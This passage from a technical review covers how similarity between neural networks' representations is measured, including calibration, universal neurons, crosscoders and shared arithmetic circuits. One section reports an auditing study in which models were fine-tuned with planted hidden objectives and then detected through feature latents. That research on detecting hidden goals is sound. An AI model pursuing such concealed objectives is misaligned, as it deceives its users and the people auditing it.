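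Depth also inflates similarity scores. Researchers seldom know which layers to compare, so they often try all pairs and report the highest score. A 32-layer model and a 24-layer model have 768 pairs of layers, and the highest of 768 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 100.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with *null calibration*. They shuffle the inputs of one model, which gives each a random partner, and recompute the score. After 200 to 500 shuffles they set a threshold $\tau$ that unrelated representations would exceed at most 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

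$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\Big(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\Big).$$

If the reported score is a maximum over layers, calibration takes the same maximum after every shuffle. Calibration can change which pair of models looks more alike. In an invented example, two small models with a raw score of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.40 get a calibrated score of 0.25, while two large models with a raw score of 0.65 and a threshold of 0.60 get only 0.125.

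### From Plato to Aristotle

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from images and others from text. They called this the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* after Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things, because they liken data such as photographs and captions to those shadows.

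Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and measured neighbour overlap with $k=10$ at the best pair of layers. Better language models had higher overlap with vision models, but the overlap was modest. It was 0.135 between DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, and the language model OpenLLaMA 3B.

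Gröger and colleagues repeated this with 17 vision models and 12 language models, or 204 pairs, and applied their calibration. They correlated each measure with the capability of the language model. Calibration lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, but only from 0.85 to 0.84 for neighbour overlap. Other measures based on the whole set of distances showed a large drop like CKA's, while other neighbour measures changed little.

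Calibration weakened the evidence that CKA similarity grows with capability, but all 204 pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure. A correlation of 0.45 is not negligible, although Gröger and colleagues see no systematic increase in the calibrated scores.

Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that is sensitive to the exact distances between very close inputs. After calibration, most pairs of models scored no higher than chance. They conclude that models are becoming more alike in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how close those neighbours are. They call this the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, after Aristotle's interest in relations. It is weaker than the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because models that converged completely would also have the same neighbourhoods.

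### Neighbours among millions

The ten nearest of 1,024 inputs are the nearest 1%, which may not be very near. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with photographs of cars. In a small collection, the closest match for both models might be the only other car. In a large one, the vision model's closest match is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car in any pose. The models then no longer agree, although both matches are sensible.

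Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries and looked for their neighbours in increasingly large collections, up to 15 million image–caption pairs. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at $k=10$ and from 0.058 to 0.001 at $k=1$. When they increased $k$ with the collection so that it always covered the nearest 1%, the overlap stayed stable.

An overlap of 0.008 among 15 million is still far above chance, but two identical representations would agree at any level of detail. Two language models, or two vision models, came much closer to that, keeping an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the same large collections. This comparison is the best evidence in the study because it shows that neighbour overlap does not collapse for every pair of models as the collection grows. It also means that the "local" agreement in the Aristotelian hypothesis is fairly coarse.

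The finding that overlap grows with capability had weaker support. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones, in the original setting with 1,024 pairs. When capability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' overlap less accurately than the newer models' average did. The old trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to plain text prediction. These comparisons varied the language model but used only DINOv2 vision models, so they don't show what happens when both language and vision models improve.

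Another experiment by Koepke and colleagues shows a limit of the overlap measure, which depends partly on how many captions each image has and how many images each caption has. Wikipedia images come with one caption each, but a photograph can be described in many ways. When the researchers added up to 11 captions per image, or up to 12 images per caption, the overlap fell. One reason is that an image's nearest neighbours may now be other images for the same caption, while the text side has only one copy of that caption.

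To find out what vision and language models share, they used ImageNet photographs with generated captions of up to 500 words. They compared vision–language agreement with the agreement between two vision models, which serves as a ceiling. Vision–language pairs reached 83 to 92% of the ceiling when measured by CKA, which depends mostly on a few broad directions of variation, but 51 to 58% when measured by RSA, which compares the order of all distances. Longer captions improved agreement only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

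Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently, though their own numbers don't fully fit this conclusion. Within a single ImageNet class, where the differences are finest, RSA reached 77 to 85% of the ceiling, well above the figure for all the photographs together.

### Links without lengths

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure that ignores distances with global measures that use them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once, so CKA might lose its trend either because it is global or because it depends on distances.

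To separate these, they needed a global measure that ignores distances, so they chose the share of links that two models' *minimum spanning trees* have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the set of $n-1$ links that connects all $n$ inputs with the smallest total length. In the example above, all three models have the same tree, which runs from sparrow to eagle to aeroplane to bus to car. Their tree overlap is therefore 1, even though the aeroplane's neighbours differ between A and B.

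You and colleagues used the same 204 pairs of models, the same 1,024 inputs and the same calibration. Tree overlap was above chance for every pair and generally grew with model size, as neighbour overlap did. They then made both measures depend on distance by giving each shared link the weight

$$w = \exp\Big(-\frac{|\log D_X - \log D_Y|}{t}\Big),$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the link's lengths in the two models, rescaled to be comparable, and a smaller $t$ is stricter. If a link is 10% longer in one model, its weight is 0.91 at $t=1$ and 0.39 at $t=0.1$. At $t=0.01$ it is almost zero.

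At $t=0.1$, neighbour overlap fell to 39% of its original value and tree overlap to 35%. At $t=0.01$, both fell below 6%. Any strict test lowers scores, so the drop alone is weak evidence. The growth of both measures with model size also flattened, which is more informative. You and colleagues take this to mean that models converge much more on which inputs are related, locally and globally, than on the distances between them.

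Tree overlap may be less global than it sounds. Across the 204 pairs, its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968. You and colleagues treat this as a sign that local and global structure converge together, but the correlation would also be high if the two measures captured nearly the same thing.

### Ordering the criteria by strength

An October 2026 preprint by Shi and colleagues supports the less flattering reading. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In a test with 2,047 inputs, these links made up about 88% of the tree links that vision and language models shared. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than chance for nearly all pairs of models, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grows with model size.

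More broadly, they aim to rank the competing measures by strength. They call one criterion stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. If two models agree exactly on all distances, they also agree on the order of those distances, and therefore on every input's nearest neighbours. Neither implication holds in reverse. For example, models A and C above have the same neighbours but different distances.

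Some criteria can't be ranked against each other. For example, spanning trees and neighbour sets both follow from the order of all distances, but neither follows from the other. Mathematicians call this kind of ordering a *lattice* if any two criteria also have a weakest criterion that implies them both and a strongest one that they both imply. Shi and colleagues place the Platonic claim at the top of the ordering, with agreement on all distances, and point out that the evidence for it came from neighbour overlap, which is near the bottom.

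This explains how several of the findings can be true together, but not why the models agree only at the lower levels. Gröger and colleagues suggest that different kinds of training may stretch distances differently while preserving their order. Shi and colleagues proved that this can happen in a small theoretical model where two learners have different training objectives. With about 17 billion training examples, 94 of 96 pairs of learners agreed on the order of all distances among eight test inputs, although the distances still differed.

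The explanation fails for real vision and language models. If it held, an increasing curve would turn one model's distances into the other's. The best such curve removed a median of only about 0.1% or less of the mismatch, beyond what a straight line could remove, across 136 pairs. The models differ in the order of their distances, not just their scale.

Shi and colleagues also repeated the test on collections growing from 256 to 16,384 photographs from the COCO dataset. The median overlap at $k=10$ fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 for vision–language pairs but hardly changed for language models that differed only in seed. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall at least partly to the finer scale of the comparison. This is close to what Koepke and colleagues had argued, so the two groups disagree here mostly about how much fine-grained agreement "convergence" should require.

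### When calibration reverses a trend

The sharper disagreement is with Gröger and colleagues, over the calibration of the best layer pair. The chance level for neighbour overlap is the same at every layer, but for CKA it depends on the layer's effective dimension. The layer with the largest effective dimension can therefore set the threshold for the whole model, even if the best score comes from a different layer. If that layer's baseline rises quickly with model size, calibration can remove a real trend.

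Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. For each family, they calculated the rank correlation between a model's size and its CKA with vision models.

| Family | Best layer pair, raw | Best layer pair, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted in Pythia, the only family in which raw scores grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept the same sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

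The mechanism is convincing because Shi and colleagues could forecast the thresholds from each model's features alone, and for three of the families they did so before computing any similarity scores. But the trends rest on few models. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for a significant rank correlation. Shi and colleagues also wrongly expected calibration to lower the Pythia trend noticeably. They expected the LLaMA-1 trend to survive if they calibrated each layer pair before taking the maximum, but it reversed again.

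The two studies' results for corrected versions of CKA are harder to reconcile. A corrected version has an average chance level of zero at every layer, so calibration should make little difference to it. Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed the trends by 0.06 or less, as expected. But Gröger and colleagues report that for their corrected version, the correlation with capability fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration. They measured the trend across all language models together rather than within families, which may explain part of the difference.

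Neighbour overlap can also depend on how activations are preprocessed. These studies follow Huh and colleagues in clipping extreme activations before any other computation. Shi and colleagues found that, at the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models, the correlation between model size and neighbour overlap was 0.84 with clipping and −0.92 without it. This result covers only one model family at one depth, but both the Platonic and the Aristotelian hypotheses rely mainly on neighbour overlap.

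### Two runs of the same training

Similarity can also be low for reasons unrelated to what a model has learned. Shi and colleagues show this with a linear autoencoder, which compresses an input $\mathbf{x}$ to $E\mathbf{x}$ and reconstructs it as $WE\mathbf{x}$. For any invertible matrix $V$, replacing $E$ with $VE$ and $W$ with $WV^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged. The task therefore doesn't determine the representation, and CKA is sensitive to most choices of $V$.

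Shi and colleagues trained pairs of these autoencoders from different random starts. With ordinary gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs came within 0.01 of a perfect CKA at any finite sample size, because each run kept traces of its starting point. With *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, the pairs agreed reliably from about 4,000 training examples upwards. Results were more mixed in small image classifiers. With 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed closely on neighbours even without weight decay, which Shi and colleagues had not predicted.

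### What remains undecided

Testing more model sizes per family, with layers fixed in advance, could show whether CKA between vision and language models grows with capability. Gröger and colleagues and You and colleagues based their image–text results only on language models from the older BLOOMZ, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Koepke and colleagues added newer language models, but nobody in this dispute has yet scaled up recent vision and language models together.

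Researchers also have no agreed score at which two representations count as the same. Gröger and colleagues note that similarity has no ground-truth scale. The best available substitute is probably a comparison against pairs of models from the same modality, as Koepke and colleagues did. Williams recommends reporting several measures, each chosen for what it ignores. None of these measures identifies which features two models share.

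## Matching neurons and features between models

Two models can place the same inputs close together in their representations without sharing any neurons or features. To identify what they share, researchers match neurons or features in one model with those in the other. The number of matches depends heavily on the matching rule.

### What counts as a match

The usual test is whether two neurons are active on the same inputs. Researchers run both networks on the same images or text and calculate the correlation between the two neurons' activations $u$ and $v$:

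$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(u-\mu_u)(v-\mu_v)\big]}{\sigma_u\,\sigma_v},$$

where $\mu$ is a neuron's average activation and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Suppose that on four images one neuron outputs 0, 0, 2, 2 and the other 0, 4, 4, 8. Their deviations from the average are (−1, −1, 1, 1) and (−4, 0, 0, 4), which gives a correlation of $8/(2\times 5.66)\approx 0.71$. Doubling either neuron's output would not change this.

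Weights are harder to compare because the residual streams of two networks don't share axes. Multiplying output weights by the unembedding matrix makes them comparable between models with the same tokens, because the result is an effect on each token.

Researchers also have to decide whether two neurons in one network may be matched to the same neuron in the other. Here are invented correlations between three neurons in network A and three in network B.

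| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

If each neuron in A is paired with its best partner in B, A1 and A2 are both paired with B1, and A3 with B2. With a threshold of 0.5, all three have a match. If no two neurons can share a partner, there are six ways to pair them up, and the best total is 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.9. This pairs A2 with B3, at 0.4, so only two neurons have a match.

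The many-to-one rule shows whether a neuron's signal is present anywhere in the other network, while the one-to-one rule is closer to comparing two inventories. The one-to-one rule can be too strict. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) give the example of one network that represents human faces with six neurons and another that uses five. The rule will match one of the six with an almost unrelated neuron, even though both networks represent faces.

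Finally, when a neuron is compared with thousands of candidates, its best match will have a fairly high correlation even if none of them really corresponds to it. Suppose the best match among random mixtures of B's neurons typically has a correlation of 0.25. Subtracting this from the best correlations above leaves 0.65, 0.55 and 0.35, so A3 no longer passes a threshold of 0.5.

### Universal neurons

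Li and colleagues trained four image classifiers, similar to AlexNet, that differed only in random seed. All four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy. In the first convolutional layer, 17% of one network's neurons had no partner in a second network with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

To see whether the unmatched neurons were unique to one network, Li and colleagues predicted each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, with an L1 penalty to keep most of the weights at zero. Predicting a neuron about as well as this method allowed took an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. Small groups of neurons therefore seem to cover the same subspaces in both networks, even when single neurons don't match. Gerasimov and colleagues later found something similar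 for unstable SAE latents. In the three deeper layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, so those layers may hold different features, though Li and colleagues did not understand why the predictions were poor.

For language models, the standard reference is *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, in which Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models from five seeds on 100 million tokens. They let each neuron $i$ in one model take its best partner from any layer of each of the other four, and subtracted a baseline:

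$$\varrho_i = \frac14\sum_{m=1}^{4}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\Big).$$

Here $\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation with a random mixture of the neurons in one layer of that model. The difference, the *excess correlation*, is high only if single neurons match better than random directions do. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron *universal* if its excess correlation exceeds 0.5, though they say there is no principled threshold.

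In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) counted as universal, compared with 1.26% in Pythia 160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but Pythia 160M has far fewer than GPT-2 small despite being close to it in size, so size is at best part of the explanation.

Universal neurons also differ from other neurons in their activity and weights. They are usually inactive but occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron that detects one specific thing. They tend to have large weights even though training penalised large weights in these models, so they probably do something useful. Gurnee and colleagues used several hundred automated tests to sort many of them into families.

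| Family | What the neurons respond to |
|---|---|
| Unigram | one particular word or part of a word; mostly in the first two layers |
| Previous-token | a property of the token before, such as containing a comma; mostly in layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | how far into the text the token is; mostly in layers 0 to 2 |
| Syntax | negation, plurals or verb forms; at all depths |
| Semantic | a topic or context, such as medical abstracts or places in Canada |

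The unigram family is the largest. It includes "alphabet" neurons, which respond to a single letter and, more weakly, to tokens that start with it. Eighteen of the 26 English letters have at least one universal alphabet neuron.

Many universal neurons are near-duplicates of one another, and 105 of them respond to the start of the text. A many-to-one rule counts every duplicate, so these neurons detect fewer than 1,253 distinct things. Few of the duplicates have nearly identical weights. Gurnee and colleagues think some may match on common features but differ on rarer ones, or may make independent errors that average out.

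The models resembled one another more closely in the roles of their neurons than in the individual neurons. In GPT-2 medium, "prediction" neurons, which raise the scores of a related set of tokens, become increasingly common from about halfway through the network. In the final layers, "suppression" neurons, which lower such scores, suddenly outnumber them. All five seeds have this pattern, and five Pythia models of 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters have much the same one. Finding the pattern takes only statistics of the neurons' output weights, without pairing neurons between models. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) extended this kind of comparison to newer architectures and found conditional enrichment neurons in the early-middle layers of 12 models.

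Only 1 to 5% of neurons are universal, but the models may store the same features in different mixtures of neurons, and so have a larger share of their features in common. One way to allow for this is to rotate one network's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measure the remaining difference.

Truong and Phan (2026), in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, did this with five small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. They trained the networks until the activations for each digit formed a tight cluster and the ten clusters were evenly spaced, so the representations should have been about as alike as training could make them. They then moved each network's final layer into the coordinates of each of the others and looked at the pattern of its outputs. In all 20 combinations, they could identify the network the layer came from using this pattern. Five networks is a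 small sample, and Truong and Phan note that they haven't shown that these differences affect behaviour. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that a small language model trained from four different seeds had strikingly similar large-scale structure each time but differed in some details.

### Crosscoders

SAE latents might be better candidates for matching than neurons, since they are meant to undo superposition. But two SAEs often disagree even when trained on the same model, so when a latent has no match in another model, the cause may be a difference between the SAEs rather than between the models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed training a single dictionary on both models at once, so no separate matching step is needed.

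This *crosscoder* has been used mostly to compare a *base* model, trained to predict text, with the *chat* model that developers make from it by fine-tuning. For an input $x$, it takes the activations $\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}$ and $\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}$ of both models and computes one strength for each latent $j$:

$$f_j(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{e}_j^{\text{base}}\cdot\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}} + \mathbf{e}_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}} + b_j\big).$$

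Each latent has a separate direction for each model, and the crosscoder uses the same strengths to reconstruct both sets of activations:

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{base}}+\sum_j f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{chat}}+\sum_j f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a penalty,

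$$\mu\sum_j f_j(x)\,\big(\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big).$$

A shared latent is active on the same inputs in both models, but its two directions need not resemble each other.

The lengths of the two directions indicate which model uses the latent. If the base model has no use for it, the penalty shrinks $\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}$ towards zero. Lindsey and colleagues measure this with the relative norm difference,

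$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\big)}\right).$$

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call a latent base-only if $\Delta_j$ is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. A latent with lengths of 2 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model has a $\Delta_j$ of 0.975, so it is chat-only. Lengths of 1 and 0.9 give 0.55, so the latent is shared. Lengths of 2 and 1 give 0.75, which is outside all three groups.

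The method extends to more than two sets of activations, and *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies it to checkpoints of a single model. An alternative is to adapt a dictionary made for one model. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with an SAE for a model before fine-tuning, then fine-tune the SAE too, to see how its latents change.

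### Latents that only seem specific to one model

Minder and colleagues found two ways the penalty can make a latent look chat-only even though both models contain the feature.

The first, *complete shrinkage*, affects features that are weaker in the base model. Suppose a latent's directions have lengths of 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. The crosscoder's penalty adds the lengths, so dropping the base direction reduces the penalty by 0.1, from 1.1 to 1. An ordinary SAE trained on both sets of activations side by side would penalise the combined length, $\sqrt{1^2+0.1^2}\approx1.005$, so dropping the base direction would reduce the penalty by only 0.005. The crosscoder's penalty therefore pushes a short direction to zero much harder, even if the base model uses the feature.

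The second, *latent decoupling*, occurs because the penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two separate copies. A shared latent with strength 1 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of $1\times(1+1)=2$. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are active on exactly the same inputs have a penalty of 1 each, for the same total of 2, and they reconstruct the activations equally well. A cataloguer who found the second version would list one shared feature as two, each unique to one model.

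To detect these cases, Minder and colleagues calculated, for each supposedly chat-only latent, what multiple of its chat direction best fits the base model's activations. They divided this by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. As a simplified example, if the feature is present in the chat model every time the latent is active, and in the base model 60% of the time at the same strength, the ratio is 0.6. A truly chat-specific latent would have a ratio near 0. The same calculation detects shrinkage when applied to the crosscoder's reconstruction error, and decoupling when applied to the reconstruction.

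They tested this on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The crosscoder with the L1 penalty produced 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed the test. A second crosscoder used *BatchTopK*, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of inputs instead of penalising lengths. Two copies of a latent take up two of the limited places, so this method favours a single shared latent. Most of its chat-only latents passed the test.

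This matters for behaviour as well as for the count. Minder and colleagues took the latents with the highest $\Delta_j$ and split them in half. They added each half's chat-model contributions to the base model's activations, ran the remaining layers of the chat model on the result, and measured how far its predictions still were from the normal chat model's. With BatchTopK, the upper half closed 50% of the gap over the first few tokens of an answer, and the lower half only 6%. With the L1 penalty, the upper half did no better than the lower. The L1 latents most affected by the two faults also had the lowest label scores. This may partly explain why Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found latents exclusive to one model hard to interpret.

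The better crosscoder found chat-specific latents for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several kinds of request that the model refuses. About 40% of its chat-only latents were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. This list is incomplete, because over whole answers the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the chat model's behaviour as the part it did reconstruct. Minder and colleagues also could not tell whether a chat-specific latent was a new feature or an old one that had become active on different inputs.

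### A reference atlas built from several models

A crosscoder trained on two models has to be retrained to include a third. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, July 2026) proposes training one dictionary on a panel of models, labelling its features once, and attaching new models to it. Such an atlas would be the closest thing so far to a common catalogue.

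Wu and Che used five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. To see how well a new model fits, they trained two atlases on four models each, leaving Mistral out of atlas A and Qwen out of atlas B. Each atlas is a BatchTopK crosscoder with 65,536 latents, trained on activations from 60% of the way through each network. The models split text into tokens differently, so Wu and Che lined up the activations by character position.

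The atlas computes its strengths $\mathbf{z}(x)$ from the four panel models together. To attach a new model, Wu and Che freeze the atlas and fit a single matrix $D$ so that

$$\mathbf{h}^{\text{new}}(x)\approx D\,\mathbf{z}(x).$$

Each column of $D$ is the new model's direction for one atlas latent, and it describes how that model's activations change when the latent is active in the panel. $\mathbf{z}$ is computed from the panel models' activations, not the new model's, so applying the atlas to a new model also requires running all four panel models on the same text.

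Wu and Che report the *fraction of variance unexplained*, which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a reconstruction no better than the average activation. They also replace each model's activations with the reconstruction and measure how much the model's prediction loss rises.

| Model | Unexplained, in panel | Loss increase, in panel | Unexplained, held out | Loss increase, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
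| Llama 3.1 | 0.31–0.32 | 0.10–0.15 | – | – |
| Gemma 2 | 0.41 | 0.02–0.04 | – | – |
| OLMo 2 | 0.38 | 0.07–0.09 | – | – |
| Mistral | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 1.04 |

The atlas leaves about a third to a half of the variance unexplained even for panel models, and more than half for a new model.

Wu and Che argue that Qwen's poor fit as a newcomer measures how much of it lies outside the panel. The loss supports them, since it rose far more for Qwen than for Mistral. The reconstruction error doesn't clearly do so, because leaving Qwen out raised it by 0.20 and leaving Mistral out raised it by 0.24. Some increase is also likely for any newcomer, because a panel model's own activations help to determine the strengths and a newcomer's do not. Holding out a second seed of one of the panel models would show how large that effect is. (An appendix also gives an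 error of only 0.117 for modified versions of Mistral, attached in the same way, and the paper does not explain the difference from 0.59.)

Wu and Che train another SAE on the remainder, $\mathbf{h}^{\text{new}}-D\mathbf{z}$, to capture what the atlas misses. They tested it by fine-tuning Mistral and Qwen to pursue planted objectives: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending Ptolemaic astronomy and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked this SAE's latents by how much more active they were on transcripts that showed the objective than on ordinary ones. A latent for the planted objective came first in every run. On Mistral, the best relevant latent ranked 12th on average with an ordinary SAE and 9th with a two-model crosscoder.

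That comparison may make the atlas look better than it is. Its SAE for the remainder was trained on the transcripts themselves, about half of which showed the planted behaviour, while the two alternatives were trained on 400 million tokens. The intervention is more convincing evidence that the latents matter. Pushing activations away from the directions of the top six latents reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of answers to none, though it could also make the answers generic.

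The remainder also contained a difference nobody had planted. On political prompts, Qwen had a group of latents for emergency powers, media suspension during unrest and arguments that put law and order above individual rights. Mistral's remainder had political latents too, but with other themes, such as refusing protest permits. Wu and Che measured refusals and law-and-order framing in Qwen, using 20 prompts for each and 50 answers per prompt, which an automated rubric scored. Suppressing the group of latents reduced refusals from 100% to 64% and law-and-order framing from 100% to 42%, while answers about subjects such as mathematics and recipes hardly changed. Wu and Che stress that the finding depends on the panel, because the same latents might have belonged to the atlas if the panel had included models more closely related to Qwen.

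### Does a joint dictionary find common features or create them?

A joint dictionary must describe several models with one list of latents, so some of the sharing it finds comes from the method. Minder and colleagues illustrate this with BatchTopK. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each of two models scores 1.2, while a latent that reduces it by 1.0 in only one model scores 1.0, so BatchTopK selects the shared latent even though the other matters more to its own model. When Minder and colleagues selected latents separately for each model, the crosscoder produced more chat-only latents, but the extra ones were more affected by decoupling and the number of genuine ones did not rise. Favoring shared latents therefore prevents some errors, but it also makes the proportion of shared latents a biased estimate of how much two models have in common.

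The encoder may also cause false sharing because it adds up evidence from both models. Suppose model A has a feature for weddings and model B has only a broader one for family life. A latent could activate because of A alone, and its vector in B would then point in the family direction, since texts about weddings are usually about families too. The latent's vectors in both models would be long, so it would count as shared.

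A stricter test is to compute the strengths from one model's activations and see how well they reconstruct the other's. *Universal sparse autoencoders*, which Thasarathan and colleagues introduced for vision models in 2025, use roughly this approach. Each model has its own encoder into a common list of latents, and training requires the latents computed from any one model to reconstruct the activations of all the models. In the wedding example, an encoder could not determine from B's activations alone when the shared latent should be active, so the latent would reconstruct A's activations badly.

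Two models can also share latents because they receive the same text. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs recover accurately labelled latents even from networks with random weights, mostly for individual words. A crosscoder trained on a real model and a random one would probably find some of these latents in both. The number of shared latents in such a pair would be a useful baseline, much like the random mixtures that Gurnee and colleagues subtracted. Their result may need a similar correction, because unigram neurons, the largest universal family, respond to individual words, which both networks receive directly from the input.

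Some of the atlas results are hard to explain as products of the method. Wu and Che found latents that were more active when a harmful request was followed by a refusal than when it was followed by compliance, and steered each held-out model along its directions for the top ten. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 28% to 58% in Mistral and from 74% to 98% in Qwen, and neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests. Wu and Che had not used either model to define the latents, and had fitted the directions only on neutral text. If the latents were just products of the method, the directions would be unlikely to affect refusals so selectively. Refusal is a favourable case, though, because instruction-tuned models generally learn some form of it.

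## When two networks run the same circuit or algorithm

Steering along matched latents can raise refusals in both Mistral and Qwen, but this does not show that the two models compute when to refuse in the same way, because two networks can share a feature and use it in different calculations. Comparing calculations is hard in large models, so much of the evidence comes from small networks trained on arithmetic, where researchers can try to account for every step.

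### Four levels of sameness

Take networks that add hours on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. Two such networks can agree at four levels.

| Level | What the networks share | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Output | the answer to all 144 sums | one may have memorised the sums while the other calculates |
| Features | each hour is a point on a circle | one may add the angles while the other averages the points |
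| Algorithm | both add the angles | the steps may take place in different layers, heads or neurons |
| Wiring | the same components and weights, once the neurons are renumbered | nothing that affects the calculation |

Two networks that match at one level can differ at the next, and the levels are not strictly nested. For example, two networks can both add angles but space the hours differently around their circles, so they use the same algorithm with different features.

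### Descent and function

Biologists distinguish two reasons why body parts resemble each other. A bat's wing and a human arm are *homologous*, meaning that bats and humans inherited the matching bones from a common ancestor. A bat's wing and a butterfly's wing are only *analogous* because they do the same job but evolved separately.

For neural networks, the clearest case of common descent is a shared checkpoint. Every attention head in a chat model starts as an exact copy of one in its base model, so any likeness is probably inherited, though the copy may acquire a new function. Shared data is a weaker link, because two networks trained on the same text from different seeds have no common ancestor. The text is more like a shared environment, but it can still make the networks alike in ways their task does not require, for example if both pick up the same quirk of the text. If two networks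 share neither a checkpoint nor data, a likeness suggests that the task, the architecture or the training method favours that structure.

The arithmetic networks below start from separate random weights and train only on a table of correct answers, which leaves little room for quirks in the data. Any structure they share is therefore good evidence that they converged on a common function.

### Addition with sines and cosines

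Modular addition keeps only the remainder of a sum after division by some number $p$, which is 12 for a clock. Nanda and colleagues found that small transformers learn it with sines and cosines. The embedding places each number on a circle:

$$\mathbf{E}_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}.$$

The whole number $k$ is the *frequency*. With $k=1$ on a clock, neighbouring hours are 30° apart. The network then needs the point at the angle $w(a+b)$, which it can get from

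$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\cos wb + \cos wa\sin wb.$$

Finally, it gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is 1 for the correct answer.

One circle may separate neighbouring answers poorly. With $p=59$ and $k=3$, the correct answer scores 1 and the number next to it scores 0.95. Trained networks use several frequencies and add their scores. With frequencies of 3, 17 and 44, the correct answer scores 3 and its neighbour scores only about 0.69.

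### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this algorithm the Clock. It has to multiply features of $a$ by features of $b$. Attention can do this, because it multiplies values by weights that themselves depend on the input, but a ReLU layer cannot easily do so. When Zhong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with its attention weights fixed at a constant, they found a different algorithm, the Pizza, which averages the two points:

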